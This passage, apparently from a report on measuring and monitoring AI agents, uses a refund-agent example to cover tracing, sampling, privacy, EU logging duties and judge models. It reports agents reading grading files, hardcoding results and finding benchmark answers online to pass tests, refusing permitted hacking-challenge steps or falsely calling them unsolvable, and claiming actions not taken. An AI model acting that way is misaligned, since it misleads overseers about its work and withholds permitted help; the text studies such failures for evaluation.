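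*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, used a measure close to the table's fifth row and got a more encouraging result. It compared successive models from OpenAI and Anthropic on tests of programming, mathematics, medicine, expert knowledge and hacking, and for each model it included only tasks that the model solved in at least two runs. Newer models solved such tasks in a larger share of runs on five of six benchmarks, all except the medical one.

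McFadyen and colleagues let a model submit up to 999 answers within a run and counted the run as solved if any answer was right. In some runs, they also told the model whether each answer was correct. When they rescored the runs without this feedback using only the first or last answer, success rates fell on most benchmarks. This matters for a refund agent, which has to get the first answer right. The experiment did not repeat the Princeton one and does not refute it.

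Claude Opus 5, which came out after the last model in the Princeton study, still has this problem. In the test by Li and colleagues described earlier, it solved about 48% of tasks in all 20 runs and succeeded in about 36% of runs on the remaining tasks. One model's result can't show a trend, but it shows that a recent agent can be fully dependable on nearly half of its tasks and unreliable on the rest. For a company deciding what to delegate, the share of tasks that an agent solves every time is more useful than an overall reliability score.

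### When repeated runs agree

Measuring outcome consistency requires knowing the right answers. A shop that doesn't have them could still run a request several times with payments disconnected and see whether the agent takes the same actions. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) analysed 1,140 traces, with ten runs for each condition, and found that more consistent behaviour was associated with more correct results. The tools in the study always returned the same output, so agents would probably be less consistent in real use.

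*GraphACM* (2026) tested how well agreement across ten runs predicts success. Its measure is the chance that a successful task gets a higher consistency score than a failed one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The method averaged 0.811, while asking the agent for its confidence averaged 0.769, so the gain is small for a method that needs ten runs. Agreement predicted success less well on a shopping benchmark, where failed runs can follow similar steps.

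An agent can also repeat the same mistake. *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence* (2026) reports that a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, failed 31 of 50 airline tasks in τ²-bench on every run and solved only one on every run. For this model, agreement between runs predicted success worse than chance. If the shop's agent always picks the first order in the list, its runs will agree perfectly even though it refunds the wrong kettle every time.

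### Simulated customers and chosen conditions

All τ-bench results depend on a language model playing the customer. In one example from Yao and colleagues, the simulated customer accepted the agent's recommended lamp without checking that it had the features she wanted. They note that real customers make such mistakes too, but it matters whether they make them as often and in the same way. *Lost in Simulation* (2026), which used τ-bench, concluded that simulated users are unreliable stand-ins for people.

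The experimenters also chose the tasks, the faults and the software around the model. Engineers usually define reliability as the probability of working without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. Rabanser and colleagues say their metrics do not give this probability, because nobody has specified the mix of requests an agent will face. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) write in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* that evidence about one configuration may no longer hold after the prompt, the model or a tool changes.

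The shop therefore can't take its failure rate from a published table, but it can copy the method. It could draw 200 past requests at random, run each five times on a copy of its database, and then repeat the runs with the payment service timing out as often as it did last winter. Its staff would first have to work out the correct refund for each request.

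## How an agent's run is recorded

The shop can rerun 200 past requests only if it kept them, along with enough detail to rebuild what the agent saw. Most of that detail is lost when a run ends unless someone set up recording beforehand.

### From one operation to a stored trace

Instrumentation is code that records what a program does while it runs. Developers can write it by hand or install a library that adds it to common agent frameworks. Each time the agent begins an operation, such as a model call or an order look-up, the instrumentation opens a span and records the start time. When the operation finishes, the instrumentation adds the end time, whether the operation succeeded, and descriptive fields called attributes, such as the name of the model.

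The first span covers the whole run and receives a random trace identifier. Every later span carries the same trace identifier, its own span identifier, and the identifier of its parent, the span that led to it. Software can collect all the spans with one trace identifier and use the parent links to rebuild the run as a tree. In *An End-to-End Agent Auditing Engine*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prefer this tree to a flat log because it keeps the causal order of the operations as well as their times.

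The tree can break where work passes to another program. When the agent calls the payment service, its instrumentation can put the trace identifier and the current span's identifier in a request header. If the payment service reads that header, its spans join the tree. If it doesn't, the agent's trace shows only that a request went out and an answer came back.

Finished spans usually go to a collector, a separate program that many applications can share. The collector may discard some traces to save money (sampling) and strip out private data (redaction) before it sends the rest to a searchable database. Both steps normally happen before anyone looks at the run, so a badly chosen rule can delete the only evidence of a failure.

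### The OpenTelemetry conventions

OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, maintains a widely used format for traces. Its conventions for generative AI set common names for operations and attributes, so that one company's software can read traces from another's. *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* defines the operation for running an agent, and *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* covers model calls and tools. The refund agent needs three operations.

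| Operation | What the span covers | Ordinary fields | Opt-in fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| `invoke_agent` | The agent's run | Agent name and version, conversation identifier, model, token counts | Instructions, messages, tool definitions |
| `chat` | One model call | Model requested, model that answered, token counts, reason for stopping | Instructions, messages, tool definitions |
| `execute_tool` | One tool call | Tool name, call identifier, type of error if there was one | Arguments, result |

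The opt-in column includes the standing instructions, the customer's messages and the model's output. Instrumentation that follows the conventions does not record these by default, because they are often large and may be private. Operators who want to keep them can put the text on the spans themselves, which suits test environments, or store it separately and put a reference on the span. OpenTelemetry recommends separate storage for production when volume or privacy is a concern, since the operator can then let engineers see timings without letting them read customers' messages. The same document still lists a common format for those references as a to-do.

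The generative AI conventions are not finished. The documents quoted above label them "Development", which means that names can still change. OpenTelemetry as a whole is well established, and Datadog's *Open Source Hub* reports that it graduated in May 2026 from the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, which hosts it. In June 2026 the project moved the conventions to their own repository, and OpenTelemetry's *Moved* now directs readers there. Wang's *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (2026) reports that the new repository kept the Development label and had no official release by 21 August 2026.

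Greptime (2026), a database company, lists OpenTelemetry's naming changes by version. Version 1.37 renamed the field for the model's provider, and version 1.41 split `invoke_agent` into two kinds of span, one for agents that run as a remote service and one for agents inside the same program. OpenTelemetry says older instrumentation should keep sending the old names unless the operator switches, so a company with several agents may have both old and new names in one database. A search under the new name will miss the runs recorded under the old one, without showing an error.

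### The wrong refund as a trace

If the model requested the orders and the refund policy together in the run with two kettles, the trace would contain seven spans. The tool names and times are invented.

```
invoke_agent refund-agent          0.0–10.0 s
├── chat                           0.0–2.1 s
├── execute_tool lookup_orders     2.1–2.5 s
├── execute_tool read_policy       2.1–2.4 s
├── chat                           2.6–5.6 s
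├── execute_tool issue_refund      5.7–6.6 s
└── chat                           6.7–9.9 s
```

With the default settings, the shop would have little more than this. No span has an error, and a correct refund would produce the same tree. The mistake becomes visible when the shop records three more fields.

| Span | Field | Content |
|---|---|---|
| First `chat` | `gen_ai.input.messages` | The kettle that arrived on Tuesday has a cracked lid |
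| `lookup_orders` | `gen_ai.tool.call.result` | Order 1041, kettle, $64, delivered three weeks ago; order 1187, kettle, $38, delivered Tuesday |
| `issue_refund` | `gen_ai.tool.call.arguments` | Order 1041, $64 |

A reader can find the error in the refund call's arguments only by comparing them with the other two fields. All three fields are opt-in.

In this tree, the refund's parent is the agent's run, not a model call, so the parent link does not show which model call led to the refund. Each tool call has its own identifier for that purpose, and a reviewer can look for it in the model's output if the shop recorded that output.

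If the shop doesn't want to store messages, it can still add its own field to the look-up span, such as the number of orders that match the customer's description. This number contains no personal details. A value of 2 would flag the run for checking, though it wouldn't prove that the refund was wrong.

### What else to record

For a reviewer to work out why the model chose the wrong order to refund, the shop needs to save the full context of each model call, meaning exactly what the software sent to the model. Saving only the visible conversation isn't enough, because the software may have shortened it, summarised it or added text that the customer never saw.

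In *From Benchmarks to Behaviors*, Hagar (2026) shows how much such hidden text can matter. He asked six models questions about the 2026 US midterm elections and kept the search results the same, but varied the memories about the user that the software supplied. When a memory expressed a preference for a publisher, that publisher was 33 to 39 percentage points more likely to appear among the first three sources cited. Someone who compared only the questions, search results and answers could not have explained the difference.

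Saving the full context every time takes more space than it might seem, because each pass through the loop resends what came before. If the first prompt has $b$ tokens and each pass adds $a$ more, the prompts for $n$ model calls contain a total of

$$nb + a\,\frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

tokens. A coding agent that starts with 5,000 tokens, adds 1,000 per pass and makes 200 model calls would send 20.9 million tokens, of which only 204,000 are new. The operator can save each piece of text once and record which pieces went into each prompt. This takes about a hundredth of the space but can still reproduce every prompt exactly.

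Storage space is barely a problem for the refund agent. Its first model call sends 2,000 tokens and each later call sends 500 more than the one before, so the three calls in a run send 7,500 tokens in total. At about four characters per token, that is 30 kilobytes per run, or 300 megabytes a day for 10,000 runs.

It also helps to record the versions of the model, the agent and its tools. OpenTelemetry has separate fields for the model requested and the model that answered, because a request for "gpt-4" can be answered by a dated version such as "gpt-4-0613". It also has a field for the agent's version, which is useful only if the shop changes the number whenever anyone edits the instructions or a tool. Another field holds tool definitions, which tell the model what each tool does, but OpenTelemetry advises against filling it by default because the definitions can be long. Hagar cites experiments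 in which a longer or more flattering description led agents to choose a tool more often. A shop could save each set of definitions once and record only its version number on every run.

Permissions are harder to fit into the standard fields. TinyFish, a software company, points out that the conventions have fields for identifying which agent ran, but not who authorised it to act or under what limits. For each refund, the shop should record the spending limit in force, the account the agent used to reach the payment service and the name of anyone who approved the payment. It should also save what the approver saw, because an employee shown only "Refund $64 for a damaged kettle?" cannot tell that the customer bought two.

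Finally, the shop needs the resulting state of outside systems, such as the entry in its payment records and the status of both orders the next morning. Most of this data is created after the last span ends, so another program has to fetch it and attach it to the run.

### Which runs to keep

Many operators of large services keep only some of their traces because storage and search cost money. The cheapest way is to decide at the start of each run whether to keep its trace. If the shop keeps a random 1% of runs, the agent produces and sends spans for only 100 of the 10,000. But the shop would then keep the trace of only one wrong refund every ten days on average, out of ten a day. The chance of keeping at least one in a week is about 51% ($1-0.99^{70}$). Repeated refunds, which happen once every ten days, would appear in the kept traces about once every 1,000 days.

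A sampling rule applied at the start of a run cannot favour failures, because nothing has failed yet. OpenTelemetry lists the attributes that instrumentation should supply when a span opens so that sampling rules can use them. For an agent's run, these are the operation, the provider, the requested model, and the server's address and port, all of which can be the same in a bad run as in a good one.

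The alternative is to decide whether to keep a trace after the run has finished. The agent then sends every span, and the collector holds them until the trace is complete, which takes more network traffic and memory. The collector also needs a time limit, and a run that pauses overnight for an approval may exceed it. The shop can handle the extra load because, at ten seconds a run and 10,000 runs a day, just over one run is in progress at any moment on average.

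Waiting to decide which traces to keep doesn't help if the rule for choosing them misses the failure. Operators commonly keep every trace with an error or an unusually long duration, but the trace of the wrong refund has neither. The shop would do better to keep every run in which the look-up found two similar orders. If 2% of customers have two such orders, as assumed earlier, this rule keeps 200 runs a day, including all ten wrong refunds. The shop could also keep a random 1% of the other 9,800 runs, for a total of 298 a day.

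These traces can give a misleading failure rate. Ten of the 298 runs, or 3.4%, contain a wrong refund, while the true rate is 0.1%. To correct for this, the shop has to count each randomly chosen run 100 times, because it stands for 100 runs, and each two-order run once.

The random part of the sample is also small. If all 98 of those runs are correct, the bound from the earlier section rules out only failure rates above about 3%, so nearly 300 bad runs a day could go unnoticed if they failed in a way nobody thought to look for. A month of such samples, all correct, lowers the bound to about 0.1%. Since the shop produces only 300 megabytes a day, it should probably keep every run for as long as its privacy rules allow instead of sampling.

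Text stored separately from the spans may follow a different retention rule. OpenTelemetry recommends that the code that uploads messages run whether or not the sampling rule keeps the span. An operator could therefore have the text of a conversation but no trace to connect it to, or keep private messages it believed it had discarded.

### Missing links and false confirmations

The company that supplies the model often sees less of a run than the shop does. In the kettle run, it receives three separate requests, and the shop does not have to tell it that they belong together. The company might match the requests by their text, since each prompt repeats the one before, but this fails when the software shortens the history or when many runs begin with the same words. Anthropic had this problem in its usage study.

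If a customer returns two days later to complain, the new run has a new trace identifier, and only a shared conversation identifier connects it to the refund. OpenTelemetry recommends that instrumentation record the conversation identifier when it is readily available, for instance when the framework manages the conversation history. A company that manages the history itself has to add the identifier.

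Even a complete trace needs to be checked against other records. The agent's closing message is the weakest evidence that a refund was issued, since the model can write that one is on its way without having requested it. The `issue_refund` span is better evidence because ordinary code writes it when the call happens. But the span shows only the payment service's response, and a bank may reject the payment an hour later.

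A span can also record an error when the action succeeded. If the payment service issues a refund but its confirmation arrives too late, the span records a timeout. An agent that tries again may refund the customer twice, and the trace will show one failure and one success. The shop can catch this by comparing the refunds in its traces with its payment records every night. It would need to record the payment service's reference for each refund, because two refunds of $64 could both be legitimate.

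The same comparison shows whether traces are missing. If the payment records show 6,000 refunds in a day and the traces show 5,700, some part of the recording has failed or another program is issuing refunds. OpenTelemetry published a blog post about this ambiguity in November 2026. An empty dashboard can mean that nothing happened or that the system stopped reporting.

### Records from inside and outside the agent

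Three research systems from 2026 record agents' runs in different places. Wang and colleagues built A2E, which records events inside the agent framework by attaching to the points where the framework calls a model or a tool. It translates each event into a common vocabulary and stores it as an OpenTelemetry-compatible span. Adapters for nine frameworks let the team pair each framework with 23 benchmarks.

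They then ran one model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, in all nine frameworks. Average correctness ranged from about 0.42 in the worst framework to 0.77 in the best. They call this difference limited because planning, tool use and efficiency varied more, but a gap of 35 percentage points would be very large for a company choosing a framework. Because the choice of framework can affect results this much, a trace should name the framework and its version as well as the model.

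The experiment on user memories used Hagar's system, TRACE, which also records from within the agent's software but keeps much more. Its log contains the full context before every model call, the exact request sent to the provider, all tool definitions, changes to files, and how the software selected and inserted each memory. The agent cannot see the logging component. Hagar designed TRACE for controlled experiments in fresh, temporary workspaces, so the results don't show what resources such a log would require for live traffic. TRACE is still a good model of what to save if a shop wants to rebuild a run later.

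Recording inside the framework misses what programs do after an agent starts them. If a coding agent runs a helper script that reads the user's private keys and uploads them, the framework records only the command that started the script. *AgentSpy* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) therefore records from outside the framework. It runs the agent in an isolated environment and logs the system calls of the agent and every program it starts. System calls are the requests that programs make to the operating system to open a file, start another program or use the network. The log doesn't depend on the agent's cooperation or on anyone having instrumented the script.

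The team ran a coding agent on 77 tasks, three times with each of three models, and then looked at the cases where all three runs passed the tests. In 18% of those cases the agent did things unrelated to the task, in 7% it read the files that the benchmark used for grading, and in 17% it ignored the developers' guidance. In one task, the agent had to find invented references in a bibliography, and the guidance was to look them up in several databases. The look-ups failed or gave no clear match, so the agent relied largely on odd-looking reference codes. It named the right three references and passed all nine tests.

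AgentSpy applies fixed security rules, such as a ban on reading private keys. The rules caught four of five categories of attack and raised no false alarms in 50 harmless runs. That sample rules out only false-alarm rates above about 6%, and even a 1% rate would mean 100 false alarms a day at the shop's volume. The team also found no significant slowdown from the monitoring, but this doesn't prove there was none.

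A record made from outside the agent would not have caught the wrong refund. AgentSpy, for example, summarises a run by its commands, its files and the hosts it contacted, but a refund agent contacts the same payment service whichever order it refunds.

| Record | Refund for the wrong kettle | Script that uploads a private key |
|---|---|---|
| Framework trace without content | Seven normal spans | One normal tool call |
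| Framework trace with content | Shows the order number | Shows the command that started the script |
| System-level record, as in AgentSpy | Same hosts as a correct refund | Shows the key file and the host |
| Payment records | Show a valid refund for order 1041 | Show nothing |

The most important record depends on what the agent can do. The shop's agent has four tools and cannot run programs, so a framework trace that includes content, checked against payment records, covers most of what it could get wrong. A company whose agent writes and runs code also needs a record made from outside the agent. Such records may become easier to collect for ordinary services. In October 2026, OpenTelemetry announced version 1.0.0 of a tool that instruments running Linux applications without changing their source code.

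### Private data and how long to keep it

The fields that reveal the wrong refund can also contain names, addresses and anything else customers write. If a customer explains that she needs the kettle for her baby's formula, anyone who can search the traces can learn that she has a baby.

Redacting personal details from the record reduces the privacy risk but can remove evidence that a reviewer needs. If a rule replaces every order number with the word "number", a reviewer can't tell which of a customer's two orders the agent refunded. A better rule replaces each order number with a consistent code, such as A for 1041 and B for 1187. A reviewer can then see that the customer complained about B and the agent refunded A. The shop can delete card numbers and street addresses, because no reviewer needs them to judge a refund. Free text is harder to redact, because automatic filters will miss some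 personal details and delete some harmless text.

Where redaction takes place also matters. If the collector redacts private text, that text has already left the agent and crossed a network. Redacting in the agent's own software avoids this, but every application then needs an up-to-date copy of the redaction rules.

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, data with consistent codes is still personal data for the shop if the shop has a key that links it back to a person, and the shop may keep it only as long as it needs it for a stated purpose. Deleting traces after 30 days would satisfy a cautious lawyer, but the shop may still need them when a customer complains on day 45 or an accountant finds an error at the end of the quarter. One compromise is to delete messages early, keep timings, versions and coded order numbers for longer, and save the full trace of any run that somebody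 has already questioned.

### The EU's duties to keep logs

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets minimum logging requirements for high-risk systems. These include systems for certain sensitive uses, such as hiring or judging whether a person can repay a loan, and safety components of regulated products. An agent that refunds kettles would probably not count as high-risk, but if the shop also let it assess customers' creditworthiness before they paid in instalments, that part of its work probably would.

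Under the Act, the provider develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name, while the deployer uses it. Four articles divide the work between them.

| Article | Who must act | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider, through the system's design | The system must be able to record events automatically over its lifetime, including events that help to identify risks and support monitoring |
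| 19 | Provider | Keep the automatic logs under its control for a suitable period of at least six months |
| 26 | Deployer | Monitor the system according to its instructions, report risks and serious incidents, and keep the logs under its control for at least six months |
| 72 | Provider | Run a documented monitoring system after sale that collects and analyses data on performance throughout the system's lifetime |

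The six-month minimum applies unless other EU or national law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. Both retention duties cover only logs under the company's control, so a deployer that rents an agent as an online service may hold very few logs. It would be wise for the contract to say who keeps the traces and how the deployer can get them.

These duties do not apply yet. They were due to take effect in August 2026 for the listed uses and August 2027 for regulated products. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, moved those dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively, as the National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.

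Article 12 does not prescribe a log format or say that logs must contain messages and tool arguments. It lists required entries only for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other bodily features. Even so, a provider would have a weak case that OpenTelemetry's default fields are enough for an agent that assesses credit, because the trace would show that the agent finished in ten seconds without an error but not whose income it looked up.

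## How recorded runs are reviewed

The shop now has 10,000 traces a day. At three minutes each, one day's traces would take one person 500 hours to read. Reviewers therefore read a few hundred, identify the kinds of failure that occur, and write automatic checks for those failures in the rest.

*Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) describes a detailed procedure for reviewing recorded runs. The researchers work at the UK's AI Security Institute, its American counterpart CAISI, the evaluation organisation METR and several other institutions. They say much of the field's knowledge comes from informal experiments and anecdotes, so their guide is best read as a summary of current practice.

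### Choosing which runs to read

Reviewers need a random sample of runs, plus runs that look suspicious because the customer complained, a tool returned an error or the cost was unusually high. Dubois and colleagues also suggest reading successful runs that took oddly few steps, since the agent may have found a shortcut.

Suppose the shop's reviewers read 200 random runs and 100 suspicious ones from the same week, with these invented results.

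| Failure | In 200 random runs | In 100 suspicious runs |
|---|---|---|
| Needless request for an order number | 4 | 6 |
| Wrong statement about the refund policy | 4 | 4 |
| Refund of the wrong order | 0 | 9 |
| Same order refunded twice | 0 | 5 |
| Total | 8 | 24 |

The suspicious runs are better for discovering failures, and every bad refund the reviewers saw was among them. But only the random runs can give a failure rate, which is 8 in 200, or 4%, with a margin of error from about 2% to 8%. Pooling all 300 runs would give 10.7%, and that number would change whenever the shop changed its rule for what counts as suspicious.

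Complaints also give a skewed picture of which failures are common. A customer who gets $64 back for a $38 kettle has little reason to write in, but one who is underpaid probably will. The shop would think its agent mostly underpays if it judged by complaints alone.

### Noting the first mistake

The reviewers read each run from the customer's request onward and note, in their own words, the first thing that went wrong, because later mistakes often follow from it. In the bad kettle run, the agent refunded the other kettle, which led it to tell the customer that his refund was on its way. Rewording that message would not correct the refund.

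But the first mistake in a run may not be the one that made it fail. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, 2025) call a mistake decisive if correcting it, and acting correctly from then on, would have turned the failure into a success. When a run has several such mistakes, they pick the earliest. For example, if the agent misspells the customer's name and then refunds the wrong order, only the refund is decisive.

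To judge whether a mistake was decisive, a reviewer has to imagine how the run would have gone if the mistake had been corrected, which is hard even for specialists. Three experts spent a total of 84 hours labelling 184 failures for Zhang and colleagues, and each was unsure about 15% to 30% of the labels. Proving that a mistake was decisive would require restoring the agent and its environment to that moment, correcting the mistake and rerunning the rest. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* considered this for its benchmark runs but could not afford it.

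### Grouping the notes into failure types

Once the notes start to repeat, the reviewers can sort them into types. Starting from a ready-made list is riskier, because people then tend to force unfamiliar failures into familiar categories. A published list is still useful afterwards as a reminder of what else to look for.

MAST, from 2025, is a widely cited list of failure types for multi-agent systems. According to *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), Cemri and colleagues derived the 14 types from more than 200 traces of seven agent frameworks. Specification problems, such as ambiguous instructions or badly defined roles, made up 41.8% of failures, misunderstandings between agents 36.9%, and poor checking of the work 21.3%. The accompanying dataset has grown to more than 1,600 labelled traces, according to *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026). In an early version of the study, Cemri and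 colleagues also tried refining the agents' roles and coordination, but *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) reports that this was not enough.

The percentages describe only the systems that Cemri and colleagues studied. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied MAST to the runs of an agent that conducts investigations and found a different mix of failures. Repeating earlier steps without progress accounted for 15.7%, ignoring the task's instructions for 11.8% and failing to ask for clarification for 6.8%. The wrong refund was a failure to ask for clarification, since the agent could have asked which kettle had the cracked lid.

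A failure can have several causes, so some lists let reviewers apply more than one label. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) does this, but it draws only on runs that ended in a wrong answer, so it would not include communication faults that did no harm.

A small team may find it most practical to group failures by the repair they need. Greyling's 2026 taxonomy, which *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* summarises, sorts failures by which part of the software around the model needs fixing. The shop could similarly have separate groups for the agent's instructions, its tools and the order database, and give each group to whoever maintains that part.

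### Grading the outcome and the path

Reviewers should grade each run's outcome (the state of the world afterwards) separately from its path (the steps the agent took), because either can be wrong when the other is right.

| | Right refund | Wrong refund |
|---|---|---|
| **Path followed the rules** | Nothing to fix | The database listed the wrong item under the order |
| **Path broke a rule** | The agent never checked the customer's identity | The agent took the first of two orders without asking |

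If the shop grades only outcomes, it will miss the skipped identity check until a thief asks for the refund, and if it grades only paths, it will miss the database error. If it combines the two grades into one score, the two wrong refunds would look the same, even though one requires changing the agent and the other requires correcting the shop's records.

Reviewers grading an agent's path should not require a fixed sequence of steps, since it makes no difference whether the agent reads the refund policy before or after it looks up the order. Song (2026), an independent researcher, proposes in *Agentic Behavior Engineering* a written contract that lists what an agent must do, what it must never do and which outcomes are acceptable. For the customer with two kettles, it would be acceptable to refund the cracked one, ask which one he meant or pass the case to an employee. Song presents no controlled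 experiment, so the proposal still needs testing.

### Writing the automatic checks

Ordinary code is the better check when a rule can determine whether the agent acted correctly. A short program can find every run in which the agent refunded an order twice, refunded more than the price or issued a refund before checking the customer's identity. It takes little compute and returns the same result every time.

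Code is bad at recognizing the same idea in different words. Dubois and colleagues give an example from Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges, on which their agents scored lower than expected. When they read some of the traces, they found that agents had refused key steps as too dangerous or had given up halfway. They searched for words such as "dangerous" and "sorry", but this missed refusals that used other words. So they wrote instructions for a judge model, a language model that labels runs, to sort the runs into one category for earnest attempts and three for kinds of refusal.

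The judge's labels matched human ones in 99% of 400 runs. While reviewing the results, the team noticed that some agents had abandoned a challenge by claiming it was unsolvable, and widened the definition of an indirect refusal to include this. Anyone who adjusts a judge in this way should test it on fresh labels, because it will tend to do better on the ones that prompted the adjustment. A refusal is also fairly easy to spot in a transcript, whereas to notice the wrong refund, a judge has to compare three separate parts of the trace.

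The guide suggests that the judge's instructions say plainly that the run is over, because judges sometimes carry on with the agent's task instead of grading it. It also suggests requiring judges to cite the relevant lines of the transcript, which makes them less likely to report things that are not there. The last suggestion is to include an "other" category for failures that nobody anticipated.

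Song adds an "indeterminate" verdict for cases a judge cannot decide. If redaction has removed the order numbers from a trace, a judge that can only answer pass or fail has to guess. Under Song's rules, an indeterminate verdict counts as a failure for safety but is left out of the calculation for quality, and the operator reports the number of cases left out separately.

### Testing the judge against people

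Before the shop relies on a judge, people need to label some of the same runs without seeing its verdicts. Comparing the labels with the verdicts gives the judge's sensitivity, which is the share of real failures it flags, and its specificity, which is the share of good runs it clears. Accuracy alone can make a useless judge look good. If 0.1% of runs contain a wrong refund, a judge that never flags anything is 99.9% accurate.

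To learn what the judge misses, people have to label runs it cleared as well as runs it flagged. When failures are rare, they need a better way to choose cleared runs than picking them at random. Suppose the judge catches eight of the day's ten wrong refunds. The other two are among roughly 9,700 cleared runs, and someone who reads 200 of those at random has about a 4% chance of finding at least one.

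The shop can get around this by testing the judge on wrong refunds it already knows about from complaints and accounting. It can also create test cases by taking good traces of customers with two orders and swapping the order number in the refund request. Dubois and colleagues also suggest synthetic cases when real ones are scarce. But made-up failures may be easier to spot than real ones, so the judge's sensitivity measured on them could be too high.

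The test result also may not hold for a new judge model, which could interpret the same instructions differently. Dubois and colleagues recommend repeating the whole validation whenever the model changes.

### Correcting the failure rate for the judge's mistakes

Even a well-tested judge gives the wrong failure rate if the shop simply counts its flags. Let $r$ be the true failure rate, $s$ the sensitivity and $c$ the specificity. The judge flags a share $s$ of the failures and a share $1-c$ of the good runs, so the share of all runs that it flags is

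$$F = rs + (1-r)(1-c)$$

Solving for $r$ gives the corrected rate:

$$r = \frac{F+c-1}{s+c-1}$$

Epidemiologists use the same correction, called the Rogan–Gladen estimator, to work out how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

Suppose the shop's judge looks for failures of any kind. It catches 80% of them, clears 97% of good runs and flags 6% of all runs. The true rate is then

$$r = \frac{0.06+0.97-1}{0.80+0.97-1} = \frac{0.03}{0.77} \approx 3.9\%$$

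Out of 10,000 runs, the judge flags 600. About 312 of those are real failures and 288 are good runs, so nearly half of the flags are wrong. It also misses about 78 failures.

The corrected rate depends heavily on the specificity. If the 97% comes from the judge wrongly flagging six of 200 good runs, the real specificity could be anywhere from about 94% to 98.6%. At 94% the formula gives a failure rate of zero, and at 98.6% it gives 5.9%. Reading 200 random runs and counting the failures would be about as precise and need no correction. Labelling 2,000 good runs would narrow the failure rate to roughly 3% to 5%, but by reading that many runs the shop could measure it directly just as well. The judge saves work because the shop can use the same labels to correct its counts every week, as long as neither the judge nor the mix of requests changes much.

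When a failure is rare, most of a judge's flags can be wrong. If the same judge looks only for wrong refunds, which occur in 0.1% of runs, it flags about 308 runs a day. Only eight of those are real failures, so about 97% of the flags are wrong. An employee who reads flagged runs for a morning may well see one or two real failures, or none, and could easily conclude that the judge is broken.

A code check can improve this a great deal by selecting which runs go to the judge. If the judge grades only the 200 or so runs a day with two similar orders, which include all ten wrong refunds, it should flag about 14 runs, eight of them actual wrong refunds. This assumes the judge is as accurate on these confusing cases as on the rest, which the shop would have to test.

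### How well models find the fault

Deciding that a run failed is easier than finding where it failed. Two studies from 2025 measured how well language models do the second.

*TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) examines 148 traces from two agent systems, one that answered questions from GAIA and a coding agent that fixed bugs from SWE-bench. Four people with debugging experience marked every error they found, which took 30 to 40 minutes per trace. They marked 841 errors, an average of more than five per trace, and 42% were badly formatted output or ignored instructions. The researchers had deliberately given the coding agent awkward constraints, such as limits on the length of its output, so the errors do not show how often such an agent would fail in normal use.

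They then asked eight language models to find the errors. The table gives results for three of the models. F1 is a score from 0 to 1 that falls when a model misses errors or reports ones that are not there.

| Judge and traces | F1 for type of error | Right location | Right type and location |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, GAIA | 0.39 | 55% | 18% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, SWE-bench | 0.15 | 24% | 5% |
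| OpenAI's o3, GAIA | 0.30 | 54% | 9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GAIA | 0.25 | 20% | 5% |

The SWE-bench traces averaged more than 600,000 tokens, too long for o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet to read. Judges tended to do worse on longer traces, so they would probably find errors more easily in a refund run, which takes up only a few thousand tokens. Some judges also rated the overall quality of runs much as people did, even though they could not pinpoint the errors. Gemini 2.5 Pro's ratings of the SWE-bench runs correlated with human ratings at 0.82. A judge like that could help the shop decide which runs a person should read first.

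Zhang and colleagues set a narrower task with Who&When, a dataset of 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems. The judge had to name the agent responsible and the step with the earliest decisive mistake. OpenAI's GPT-4o was tested on this task using three methods. The figures below average its results over two kinds of system, and over tests where it was and wasn't given the right answer to the original question.

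| Method | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 20.6% | 11.6% |
| Read the whole log at once | 53.5% | 8.7% |
| Read one step at a time until a mistake appears | 32.1% | 14.2% |
| Repeatedly choose the half that contains the mistake | 40.5% | 13.6% |

Reading the whole log helped the judge identify the agent but made it worse than chance at finding the decisive step. On the longest logs, of 93 to 130 steps, all three methods found almost none of these steps. Accepting any answer within five steps of the right one raised the success rate for whole-log reading on the hand-built system to 43%, which might save a human reader some time.

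The judges' verdicts were more useful in aggregate. For the hand-built system, every method correctly identified the agent that caused the most failures, even though many individual verdicts were wrong. That may be enough for an engineer deciding which component to improve first. But this result comes from one system, and if a judge is biased towards attributing failures to one agent, its totals will be wrong too.

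These scores are for models from 2024 and the first half of 2025, and a current model may do considerably better. Researchers are still developing attribution methods such as *DCFA* (2026) and systems such as *TraceSIR* (2026), in which models write whole reports about traces. *TraceSIR* warns that the quality of its reports may depend on the underlying model. A company choosing a judge would learn more from testing it on 50 of the company's own failures than from either table.

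### How reading logs changed benchmark scores

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* reports 21,730 runs of nine models on nine benchmarks, which cost about $40,000. It then reviewed runs from four of the benchmarks with Docent, a tool that uses language models to search transcripts for behaviour the user describes. The findings changed how some of the scores should be interpreted.

Some scores were too high. On AssistantBench, which asks agents to research questions on the web, the team found eight cases in which an agent had located the benchmark's answers online. On two scientific coding benchmarks, agents sometimes wrote a plausible result directly into the program to pass the tests. Using Docent, the team also found the test tasks in the airline agent's file of worked examples, but only after spending about $1,000 on runs it then had to discard.

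Other scores were too low. AssistantBench includes an instruction not to guess, and some models, including Claude Opus 4.1, followed it so strictly that they gave no answer even after finding the right information. In roughly 40% of failed tasks on three benchmarks, the agent ran into an obstacle such as a crashing browser or a missing file. That doesn't mean it would have succeeded otherwise, since agents that succeed also hit obstacles.

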